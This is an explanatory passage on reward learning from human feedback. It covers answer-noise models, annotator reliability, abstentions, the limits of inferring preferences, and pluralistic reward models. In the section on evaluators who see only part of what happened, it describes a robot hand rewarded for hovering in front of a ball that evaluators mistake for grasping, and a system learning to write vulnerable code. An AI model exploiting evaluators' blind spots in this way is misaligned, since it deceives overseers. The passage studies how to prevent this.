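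Focusing the person's attention makes the problem worse. Suppose path A stays well clear of the laptop but tips the mug, while path B passes closer to the laptop but keeps the mug upright. The robot asks the person to focus on the laptop, but they choose B because they don't want a spill. With β set to zero for tilt, the model can account for the choice only as a preference for being near the laptop or as a mistake. Choosing questions with the same model doesn't avoid such pairs, because the model ignores the difference in tilt.

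A "neither" option lets the person reject both candidates. For example, suppose a system in CoinRun assigns a probability of 45% to "move right", 45% to "reach the end wall" and 10% to "something else". It shows the person one image for each of the two named candidates. Someone who meant one of them picks its image 95% of the time, and someone who meant something else picks at random.

| Answer | "Move right" | "Reach the end wall" | "Something else" |
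|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| First image, when people must choose | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% |
| "Neither", when people may say so | 18% | 18% | 64% |

A forced choice leaves "something else" at 10% whichever image the person picks, while the system becomes much more confident in one of the named candidates. The last row assumes that people say "neither" 80% of the time when they meant something else and 5% of the time when they meant one of the named candidates. If the system had given "something else" a probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero under Bayes' rule whatever the person said. The "neither" option is therefore useful only if the system gives some probability to a candidate it hasn't thought of.

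The question doesn't need a separate button if the person first chooses the better option and then labels it. In an example screen from Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, the most positive word on the list is "bad", which the person selects and then labels negative. The answer shows which word is most positive and that even that word isn't positive. By their estimate, picking from two words and labelling the choice takes about 5.3 seconds, less than a second longer than labelling a single word. As its second step, the robot could ask whether the better path is acceptable and, if not, what is wrong with it. Someone who replied "the mug is full" would have given the robot the candidate it lacked.

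## What should be inferred from noisy, inconsistent or missing answers?

People rarely give the robot an answer as informative as "the mug is full". Usually they click on one of two paths, and they may have slipped, misread the question or had no opinion. To learn from the click, the robot needs an answer model, which gives the probability of each possible answer under each candidate reward. Robots with different answer models can draw opposite conclusions from the same clicks.

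### How likely is a wrong answer?

The most common choice is the Boltzmann answer model, in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward:

P(choosing x) = e^(β r(x)) / Σ e^(β r(y)).

The sum runs over all the options, including x. With two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from Bradley and Terry's other form, where each option has a positive strength p and A is chosen over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Replacing each strength with e^r gives the same result.

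Choices are random when the rationality parameter β is 0 and, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, approach perfect optimality as β goes to infinity. If A's reward is higher by 1, the person picks A 62% of the time when β is 0.5 and 95% when it is 3. Only the product of β and the reward difference matters, so comparisons can't separate weak preferences from carelessness.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same idea to other behaviour. Someone who pushes a robot away or switches it off has also made a choice, which the robot can use as evidence about the reward.

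In the Boltzmann model, people make most of their mistakes when the options are almost equally good, while in a constant-rate model they are equally likely to make a mistake on every question. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, includes a simulated teacher that reverses its answers at a constant rate. Christiano and colleagues combined the two models by adding a 10% chance of a random answer to the Bradley-Terry formula. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer under each model.

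| Answer model | Reward difference of 0.1 | Difference of 1 | Difference of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 48% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Constant rate of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, with a 10% chance of a random answer | 48% | 29% | 5.6% |

The choice of noise model matters most when an answer is surprising. Suppose R1 favours path A by 10 and R2 favours path B by 10. Under the plain Boltzmann model with β = 1, one click on B multiplies the odds in favour of R2 by about 22,000, so a single slip could nearly eliminate the right candidate. With the 10% chance of a random answer included, the click multiplies the odds by at most 19.

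The Boltzmann model can also fail when some options are nearly identical. If someone is equally likely to choose a path past the laptop or a path around it, adding a second, similar path around it lowers the model's probability for the path past the laptop from 50% to 33%. A real person may still go past the laptop 50% of the time and divide the other 50% between the two similar paths.

A model may also be wrong about what people are comparing. *RoDiF* (2026) describes a task that gives a reward only for reaching a goal. If two clips both end before the goal, their total rewards are equal, and the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. But people may prefer the clip in which the robot was moving towards the goal. *RoDiF* therefore bases its answer model on how good each action is compared with what the person expects in that situation, instead of on the reward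 collected so far.

### When repeating a question adds nothing

Suppose R1 and R2 are equally likely at first, and each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The person answers R1 twice and R2 once. Bayes' rule gives R1 a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064 and R2 a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016, so R1 has a probability of 0.064 / 0.080 = 80%. A single answer for R1 would have given the same result, because the answer for R2 cancels out one of the two answers for R1.

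Advise, the algorithm that Erskine and colleagues extended, relies on the same cancellation. It multiplies the weight of each action by

(C / (1 − C))^Δ,

where C is the probability that the trainer's feedback is right and Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals.

Now suppose the 20% error rate has a different cause. There is a 20% chance that the person misunderstood the question, and if so they give the same wrong answer every time. Otherwise they are always right. One answer is still 80% reliable, but asking again gives no new information.

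| Matching answers for R1 | Probability of R1 if errors are independent | Probability of R1 if errors come from a fixed misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 80% |

After ten matching answers, a system that assumes independence calculates the chance of error as about one in a million, when the true chance is one in five. Suppose the robot gains 10 by shredding papers that are rubbish and loses 100 by shredding papers the owner wanted. Shredding is worthwhile only if the probability that the papers are rubbish is above about 91%. If the robot assumed independence, it would calculate a positive expected payoff after two matching answers and shred the papers. Its true expected payoff would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

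Real answers probably contain both random slips and consistent errors. If a person's underlying judgment is right 80% of the time and they slip at random in 10% of their answers, a single answer is right 74% of the time. Repeating the question averages out the slips and raises accuracy towards 80%, but no further, because the consistent errors remain.

Vague criteria are a common source of fixed misunderstandings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Each may answer very consistently, so asking them again would make the system more confident without revealing the problem. The paper recommends interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria and checking statistically whether groups respond differently to the same item.

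### Reversals, cycles and framing

People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar chatbot exchanges, or very similar prompts, on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in the PRISM data set and 36% in the PluriHarms data set. One PRISM annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

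They also tested framing, the effect of wording the same content differently. In three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points between wordings. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in the other. But PluriHarms never showed anyone the same prompt twice, so some of these differences may be inconsistency that would have appeared even with identical wording.

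The order of options can also affect answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason. Randomising the order prevents this bias from consistently favouring one candidate, and repeating a question with the sides swapped shows how strong the bias is.

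Asking people to confirm their choice is a poor check. Wu had 50 participants choose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explain their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. Many probably had no strong preference, since their choices matched the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time. They also could no longer see the two replies side by side.

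Preferences can also form a cycle. In a constructed example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), people prefer reply b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. No reward function can reproduce this, because b's reward would have to be higher than d's, d's higher than c's, and c's higher than b's. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers still assigns each reply a reward. Here, people on balance prefer one group of replies in pairwise comparisons, but the fitted rewards are higher on average for the other group.

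A single cycle is weak evidence of anything unusual, because someone who answers three comparisons among three options by flipping a coin will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. To be stronger evidence, the cycle needs to persist when the person answers the same questions again.

### Careless people and missing features

A system that assumes every contradiction is a mistake may overlook a preference that none of its candidates can express. The owner in the earlier example wants the robot to avoid the laptop only when the mug is full, and otherwise to take the short path past it. They follow this rule in 95% of their answers, but none of the robot's candidates depends on whether the mug is full. If half the questions show a full mug, the owner picks the path away from the laptop half the time, and the robot may infer that the laptop doesn't matter or that the owner is answering at random.

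Repeating the questions would expose the mistake. The owner would answer a repeated question the same way about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), while someone answering at random would do so 50% of the time. The repeats should come some time later, because a person may remember a recent answer and repeat it.

| Check | Careless person | Reward that no candidate can express | Fixed misunderstanding |
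|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question later | Answers often change | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same |
| Ask questions with obvious answers | Some errors | Few errors | Few errors, unless the misunderstanding affects them |
| Look at the answers the best candidate mispredicts | No pattern | They have something in common, such as a full mug | Possibly very few, because a wrong candidate fits well |
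| Ask the person what the question means | Correct explanation | Correct explanation | The misunderstanding may come out |

Merker and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot estimates how well any of its candidates explains a person's input, and flags input that none of them explains. Their own model's attention weights cover a case between carelessness and a missing feature, such as someone who answers reliably about spills but not about the laptop.

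Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention explains only part of this inconsistency, so better instructions and stricter screening would not be enough to fix it. They report that it persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. In PluriHarms, they found that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

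### Several annotators

If several people answer, the system should weight each answer by that person's reliability. An answer from someone who is right with probability C multiplies the odds in favor of their choice by C / (1 − C). That factor is 9 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% annotator outweighs five 60% annotators (1.5⁵ is about 7.6). Someone who is right 20% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 80% of the time, provided the system knows to reverse their answers.

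The system usually has to estimate these reliabilities without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and its simplest form works as follows.

1. Assume that the majority is right on every question.
2. Estimate each annotator's reliability by comparing their answers with the assumed ones.
3. Work out the likely answers again, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators.
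4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Erskine and colleagues keep a probability distribution over each trainer's reliability rather than a single estimate, so they don't treat a trainer who has been right three times out of three as infallible. They also start from what the agent has already learned from the rewards in its environment, which gives them some evidence besides the trainers' answers about which actions are good.

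Agreement among annotators alone cannot show which answers are right. If every supposedly right answer were wrong, and every annotator who seemed right 80% of the time were right 20% of the time, the observed answers would be just as probable. A method that infers reliability from agreement therefore has to assume that most people are right more often than wrong. It can also fail if annotators share a misunderstanding. If four people misread a criterion in the same way and a fifth reads it correctly, the method will rate the four as reliable and the fifth as careless. Some disagreements are also lasting differences in values, which reliability weights would misrepresent as errors.

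### What "I don't know" reveals

An abstention is "I don't know", a refusal, or no response. It is evidence like any other answer, and under Bayes' rule it favours the candidates under which the person would have been more likely to abstain. Suppose two paths differ greatly in reward under R1 but are nearly tied under R2, and people abstain on 10% of clear choices and 60% of near-ties. If R1 and R2 start out equally likely, one "I don't know" lowers the probability of R1 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%.

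What the robot should infer from an abstention depends on the reason for it. If the owner can't make out what the clips show, they may be just as likely to abstain under both candidates, in which case the probabilities shouldn't change. The owner may also abstain because the options are hard to compare. If one path might endanger the laptop and the other might wake a baby, the owner might care about both risks but be unable to rank them. A robot that recorded this as a near-tie would wrongly conclude that the owner considers the paths almost equally good.

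Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" can help. Christiano and colleagues gave people both options when comparing two clips. When people called the clips equally good, the reward model was trained to predict a 50% chance of each being preferred. Pairs that people couldn't compare were left out of the data.

Simulated teachers make the same distinction more precisely. *RIME* (2024) describes an "Equal" teacher, which declares a tie when the total rewards of two clips differ by less than a threshold, and a "Skip" teacher, which declines to answer when both totals are below a threshold. A skip from the second teacher means that both clips are bad. An ordinary comparison can't show this, so a system that discarded skipped questions would lose the information.

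In other cases, an abstention mainly shows whom to ask next time. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) considers annotators who can label only the part of the data they know about. The learner doesn't know beforehand how often they will abstain. An earlier version, *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2017), suggests that it is important to learn each annotator's pattern of abstention to avoid wasting questions.

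People who can't abstain often answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research showing that offering "I don't know" as an option dramatically changes the distribution of answers. Some respondents who lack an opinion give one to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

### Finding a threshold through abstentions

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, worked out when abstentions reduce the number of questions a system needs. In their basic problem, the system searches for a threshold between 0 and 1, as the delivery robot did, but the person can now answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain.

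The algorithm keeps a range that should contain the threshold. In each round, it repeatedly queries the points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along that range, and checks the answers for one of two patterns.

- The answers at an outer point clearly favour one verdict. For example, if the person mostly says that the distance at the quarter point is too close, the threshold is probably further along.
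- The person answers clearly more often at an outer point than in the middle. If people abstain more the closer they are to the threshold, the threshold is probably nearer to the middle than to that outer point.

Either pattern lets the algorithm discard a quarter of the range, without knowing how often the person abstains or makes mistakes. Yan and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm stops, its estimate is accurate with high probability, assuming that abstentions never become less likely as a distance gets closer to the threshold and that the answers people give are right at least half of the time.

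How much the abstentions help depends on how they change near the threshold. Suppose that at a distance Δ from the threshold, the person abstains with probability 1 − Δ^a and any answer they give is wrong with probability ½(1 − Δ^b). The algorithm can then use the rising rate of abstention to find the threshold to within ε, and needs about

ε^(−a)

questions, however fast the errors increase. If the abstention rate only has to stay at or below 1 − Δ^a, it may be flat around the threshold. The algorithm then has to rely on the noisy answers and may need about

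ε^(−a − 2b)

questions. For a = b = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 questions in the first case and a million in the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A person who abstained on 68% of questions everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 would reveal nothing about where in that interval the threshold was.

Yan and colleagues also compare a person who abstains when unsure with one who guesses at random instead. If both are unsure with probability 1 − Δ, finding the threshold to within 0.01 takes about 100 questions with the first person and 10,000 with the second. The researchers explain that a noisy label, unlike an abstention, may mislead the algorithm.

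That is true only if people abstain most near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is at 0.1, but people abstain most around 0.7 because the camera angle makes those distances hard to judge. They will answer more often at 0.25 than at 0.5, so the algorithm may discard everything below 0.25, including the threshold. The proofs also assume that repeated answers to the same question are independent, which is false if a person misunderstands the question the same way each time.

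### Why answers cannot show how reliable they are

A natural response to these difficulties is to learn the answer model from the data together with the reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Many combinations of reward and planner can produce the same behaviour, such as an owner always choosing the path away from the laptop.

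| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the mug away from the laptop | Picks the best option | Chooses the path away from the laptop |
| To bring the mug near the laptop | Picks the worst option | Chooses the path away from the laptop |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Chooses the path away from the laptop |

For any reward and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward altogether. Collecting more observations doesn't help, because the problem remains even if the system knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever policy the system then follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half of the worst regret possible.

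In the Boltzmann formula, reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every prediction unchanged. The designer can rule out the reversed reward by choosing a positive β, but no answer can confirm that choice.

The usual way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each combination of reward and planner. The program for the reversed combination is about as short as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. The program for "nothing in particular" with a fixed habit is close to the shortest possible, because it only has to specify the behaviour. A realistic account also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, so its program is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it, and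 their results assume a reasonable programming language.

People routinely infer one another's wishes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational. They call these normative assumptions because they can't be learned from observation, and they hope that a few will be enough for a system to learn the rest from data. For example, a designer could assume that people rarely choose an option that is obviously worse for them.

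*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that what a system can infer from someone who is still learning to act well depends heavily on what it assumes about them. If the system assumes only that the person's average performance approaches the best possible, it can learn which action they prefer in each situation but, in general, nothing else about their reward. If it assumes that they follow the Boltzmann model, it can estimate the whole reward, with an error that depends on how often they visit each situation. But the paper notes that someone who fit this model perfectly would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which real people can't do.

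### Confidence in the wrong candidate

A wrong assumption about how often people answer correctly can make a system very confident in the wrong candidate. On some questions, most people make the same mistake. In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, people read about an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose a system assumes that people are right 80% of the time, but on one kind of question they are right only 40% of the time. After 100 answers, about 40 will favour the right candidate and 60 the wrong one. The system will then put the odds in favour of the wrong candidate at 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one.

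Standard accuracy checks may not reveal such damage. Wu trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot replies after reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 replies was no better than choosing at random, as measured by a model trained on the original labels. The damaged model's own scores for the chosen replies still rose as the number of options grew. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing those on the clearest 30%. Reversing every label on the close pairs is harsher than ordinary carelessness, which would make those answers random.

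Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct for bias by giving each answer its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the system sets

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the level of suspicion D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, β is 0.98 for an answer with D = 0.1 and 0.02 for one with D = 0.9. D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so a person's answer to the Linda problem still counts fully if they avoid the trap.

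Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. The resulting language models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the correction. Because most of the labels favoured the biased answer, the correction must have come from the language model's assessment of which answers were biased. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, that assessment is the normative assumption. Relying on it is reasonable for probability puzzles, which have correct answers, but harder to defend for questions about what someone values.

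*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) suggests a way to avoid part of this problem when testing an answer model. A model that can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known can't be used to infer an unknown reward correctly. Designers could therefore give people a goal, as the experimenters did in the mushroom and coffee-mug studies, and check whether the model predicts their answers. Passing wouldn't prove that the model also works for people's own preferences.

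A system can also keep several answer models and give each a probability, as it does with candidate rewards. Suppose two candidates start out equally likely and the system gives a 5% probability to the person having consistently misread the question. No number of matching answers can then raise either candidate above 95%. Going higher would take different evidence, such as the person's explanation of what they think the question means.

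## What if people cannot settle the question?

A person can understand a query, answer it carefully and still not settle which candidate reward is right. This can happen for four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Why people cannot settle it | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| They lack facts or cannot see what happened | On video, a robot hand in front of a ball seems to be holding it | Show another camera angle. Answers change, and people then agree |
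| Their concepts do not cover the case | Engineers create beings who want to serve but do not enjoy it | More facts do not help. Answers follow whichever familiar comparison the question suggests, until someone offers a new distinction |
| They hold settled but opposed views | Whether a human embryo has human rights | Each person gives the same answer every time, but people differ |
| There is no fact about what they meant | How much pain to accept for how much liberty, in every possible future | Answers still shift with wording and order after people have had the facts and time to think |

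The engineered servants and the balance between liberty and pain are Armstrong's examples.

An even split between "yes" and "no" can come from opposed camps or from people who have no view. Designers can tell which by repeating questions to the same people and comparing how often they agree with themselves and with each other. Members of opposed camps agree with themselves much more often than with each other, while people who answer at random do both equally often. It makes sense to run this check after everyone has seen the same evidence, because people who have seen different evidence can look like opposed camps.

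No test can directly show that the question has no answer. Designers can only rule out other explanations for why people can't settle it, and somebody may later supply a missing fact or a useful distinction. Strong feelings don't show that an answer exists either. Under the heading "Strong underdefined preferences", Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could be passionately loyal to both Croatia and Yugoslavia without ever having had to rank them.

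### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

In the robot hand example, people judged videos of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it was grasping the ball and approved. Lang and Forré (2025) use this case to explain their remedy in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Ordinary reward learning attributes the approval to what the hand did, so it rewards putting the hand in front of the ball. Designers who know what the viewers believed can attribute the approval to grasping instead.

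Earlier work by Lang and others represented a belief as a probability distribution over everything that might have happened. Suppose a viewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the hand in a front-view video is grasping, and gives the video a score of 7.4. If g is the reward for grasping and h the reward for hovering, then 0.8g + 0.2h = 7.4. Rewards of 10 and −3 fit this equation, but so do 7 and 9, which would make hovering the better behaviour. The same viewer then sees a side view, thinks the chance of a grasp is 10%, and gives a score of −1.7. Only 10 and −3 fit both scores, so the designers can recover the reward even though the viewer was never sure what had happened.

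People don't really form probabilities over whole sequences of events, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features, each with a number for how strongly the person thinks it is present. In one of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
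| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice the second row from the fourth shows that one unit of non-linear plot is worth 2. Moral lessons must then be worth −1, scariness 1 and rule-breaking −2. Without story 3, the designers could not tell how Alice values scariness. But if they already knew that each child's values for scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite, the other three stories would be enough.

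In another example, a person scores four computer programs based on four features, one of which is a security vulnerability. One program has a vulnerability, but the person doesn't notice it and believes none of the programs has one. Their scores therefore fit any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive value, and a system could learn from them to write vulnerable code. Adding a fifth program with a vulnerability that the person does notice removes the ambiguity, even if they still miss the first.

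In the general condition, the function E turns a set of feature values into the scores the person would give, and the function Λ turns the same values into the true worth of every possible behaviour. If two sets of values differ by d, the person's scores are the same for both when E(d) = 0, and the difference matters only if Λ(d) is not 0. The remaining ambiguity is therefore the set of all Λ(d) for which E(d) = 0, leaving out any d that the designers can rule out beforehand. This ambiguity is sure to vanish if every feature combination that can really occur is a weighted sum of the combinations the person believes they saw.

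In practice, this means designers should include queries where the person can recognise each feature that matters. But the theory assumes the designers know the features, how strongly each is really present, and what the person believed. In the code example, they would need some other way to find vulnerabilities, and the person would only judge how bad a vulnerability is. Designers also can't use the scores to confirm the belief model, just as they can't use a person's answers to tell how reliable those answers are.

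Lang and Forré relax these assumptions with what they call a covering model. It must be able to represent every combination of true values and scores that the correct model could, but it doesn't have to match the person's beliefs exactly. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, designers can use it in place of the correct one. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the correct one, so it may need more data. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, a preliminary idea they leave for others to test.

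### When no existing concept fits

Even a complete description of the engineered servants' minds would not settle whether it is wanting to serve or enjoying it that makes service acceptable. People condemn servitude in cases where the servants don't want it, suffer from it and can't leave. Wanting to do something usually goes along with enjoying it, so people have rarely had to choose between the two.

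Sometimes a concept has more than one reasonable successor. In AXRP, Armstrong says that the old idea of temperature has two direct descendants, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of hot and cold. Someone asked which one the word originally meant could truthfully reply that people had not yet distinguished the two. If the person then picks one, the system should record the choice as a new decision, not as evidence of an earlier intention.

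Such a decision has more serious consequences when it defines a reward than when it defines a dictionary entry. Armstrong's example is happiness in people who cannot form new memories. If the designers decide that these people are not "truly" happy, their happiness stops counting towards the reward, and the system may sacrifice it for other goals.

The best response to some cases is to prevent them. Armstrong argues that nobody needs to work out the ethics of a race of willing servants if nobody creates one. He makes a similar suggestion on AXRP about creatures that would blur the line between human and non-human, on which human rights depend. Prevention works only if somebody recognises the difficulty before an engineer or an AI system makes the creatures.

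### When people disagree

Armstrong observes that some of the biggest fights over human rights are about embryos, for which the line between human and non-human is already blurred. Many people on each side have the facts and concepts they need and have made up their minds.

Standard reward learning does not record a split like this. If 70% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It would give the same advantage if each annotator had a 70% chance of choosing A. A chatbot trained to maximise the fitted reward gives reply A every time, so the other 30% have no effect on what it does. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite an agreement rate of only about 63% between annotators on one of Anthropic's collections of chatbot comparisons, where coin flips would give 50%.

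A single fitted reward also doesn't capture how much people care. Suppose 60 people gain 1 unit each from reply A and 40 people lose 10 each. Most people prefer A, so A gets the higher reward, although it leaves people 3.4 units worse off on average.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward with a weighted set of rewards. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies A and B, the weighted share of rewards that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The error is the squared gap between these two shares, averaged over pairs. If 70% of annotators prefer A, a single reward has an error of at least 0.09 on that pair, because it can only score one reply higher. Ten equally weighted rewards, seven of which score A higher, have an error of zero on the same pair.

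The number of rewards needed to keep the average error below ε grows only as 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. The practical method therefore adds one reward model at a time and trains each on the error the others leave. In experiments, the resulting sets matched the annotators' shares more closely than the best possible single reward could.

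*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* does not use records of who gave each answer, and this limits what its set of reward functions can represent. Suppose annotators split evenly on two yes-or-no questions. Those who say "yes" to the first may all say "yes" to the second, or they may all say "no". Both questions split evenly in either case, so a perfectly calibrated set may consist of combinations of views that nobody holds.

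Another theorem shows that designers can remove outliers, meaning rewards that disagree unusually often with the population, without losing too much calibration. This is meant to exclude extreme views, but it can also exclude a minority. Suppose 10% of annotators disagree with the other 90% about every pair. A reward that represents the minority disagrees with the population 90% of the time, while the majority's reward disagrees 10% of the time. With one permitted setting of the theorem (β = 5 and ε = 0.001), a reward that disagrees more than about 69% of the time is an outlier. The designers could remove the minority's reward and the theorem's guarantee would still hold, but they would again have a single reward that hides the disagreement between annotators.

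Wang and colleagues keep a distribution in a different way. A frozen language model converts a prompt and a reply into a list of numbers. A small diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, then uses these numbers to refine random noise into a reward, step by step. Repeating this from fresh noise gives a sample of rewards, which can form several clusters. If half the annotators would rate a reply 2 and the other half 8, the rewards should gather around 2 and 8, whereas a model limited to a bell curve would centre on 5, even though no annotator would give that rating.

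On five benchmarks, the diffusion model matched or beat two other reward models built on the same language model and data. Wang and colleagues also compared its samples with repeated human ratings of the same replies, and found that the samples split into clusters more often as the raters disagreed more. The model's decisions improved when it set aside uncertain cases or ranked replies by a cautious estimate instead of the average, and chatbots trained with its rewards performed better. In ordinary use, however, the system averages the samples into one number, so a reply that people rate either 2 or 8 again gets the same score as one that everybody rates 5. The benchmarks are also weak evidence about minority views, since they mostly check whether a model picks the reply labeled as better.

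Neither method determines whose answer should govern an action. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* suggests three ways to use its set of rewards: show the user a range of replies or a consensus statement, let the user choose a viewpoint, or pick a reward at random in proportion to its weight. These suit a chatbot, which can answer each user differently. A hospital robot told to discard an embryo can't both discard it and keep it. Letting the user choose assumes that no one else has a say, and a random choice would let a 30% minority decide 30% of such cases, even when the action is irreversible. Voting, individual rights and a veto for those most affected would each give different results, and the annotators' comparisons don't show which rule to use. The designers also influenced the weights when they chose the annotators.

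### When there is nothing to discover

Even a single person with full authority may have no answer to how liberty should be balanced against pain. Armstrong says no one knows the exact balance "across the cosmos". He thinks this matters less than it seems, because a vast range of trade-offs would lead to very good worlds.

He therefore argues for a permanent compromise among the candidates. In AXRP, he suggests giving each candidate diminishing returns, for example by adding up the logarithms of their rewards. Suppose a system divides one unit of resources between liberty (a) and the relief of pain (b), with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If it maximises 0.6a + 0.4b, it gives everything to liberty. If it maximises 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b, it gives 0.6 to liberty and 0.4 to relief, because the logarithm falls without limit as either amount approaches zero.

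The result depends on where each reward has its zero. Adding 1 to the reward for relief turns its term into 0.4 ln(b + 1), and the system again spends everything on liberty. People's choices would not show which version is right, because adding the same constant to every option's reward doesn't change how the options compare. The designers would have to choose the zero themselves.

A compromise also fails if the candidates are direct opposites. Armstrong's interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined one candidate that always rewards a rise in his bank balance and another that switches to rewarding a fall once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Past that length, the two never reward the same change. Armstrong accepted that strictly opposed values can't be combined in this way, and described his conservative mixture as a placeholder for a full method. But he thought such reversals would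 usually leave some trace in a person's behaviour, and that a system could otherwise ignore them, as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse tomorrow.

Another option is to use meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how their values should be extended. Someone may want their values to stay consistent, to respect individuals, or not to reverse for arbitrary reasons. Armstrong suggests scoring each candidate on several such criteria, along with simplicity, and choosing the one with the best overall score. This would probably eliminate Filan's second candidate, because most people would reject the blockchain rule if asked about it.

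Meta-preferences are less helpful with liberty because they may conflict. Respect for individuals may favour more liberty, while consistency with how people treat animals may favour less pain. Weighing these two criteria raises the same kind of problem again. Meta-preferences may also fail to cover new cases. Armstrong acknowledges that judging whether a concept has extrapolated "well" is a value judgement that also has to be extrapolated. He leaves open whether to start from particular preferences or from meta-preferences, which could lead to different results.

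People could instead deliberate over a long period. Armstrong's favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He considers this a successful extrapolation, even though it contradicted what the original authors intended. But he thinks people who started again from the same instincts about fairness might have arrived at a different concept of equality. Deliberation may therefore create an answer that did not exist before. When Yugoslavia broke up, Armstrong's nationalist would have had to take a side, but that choice wouldn't show which side they had "really" been on ten years earlier. Deliberation also takes time, and an AI system that talks to people throughout could influence what they conclude.

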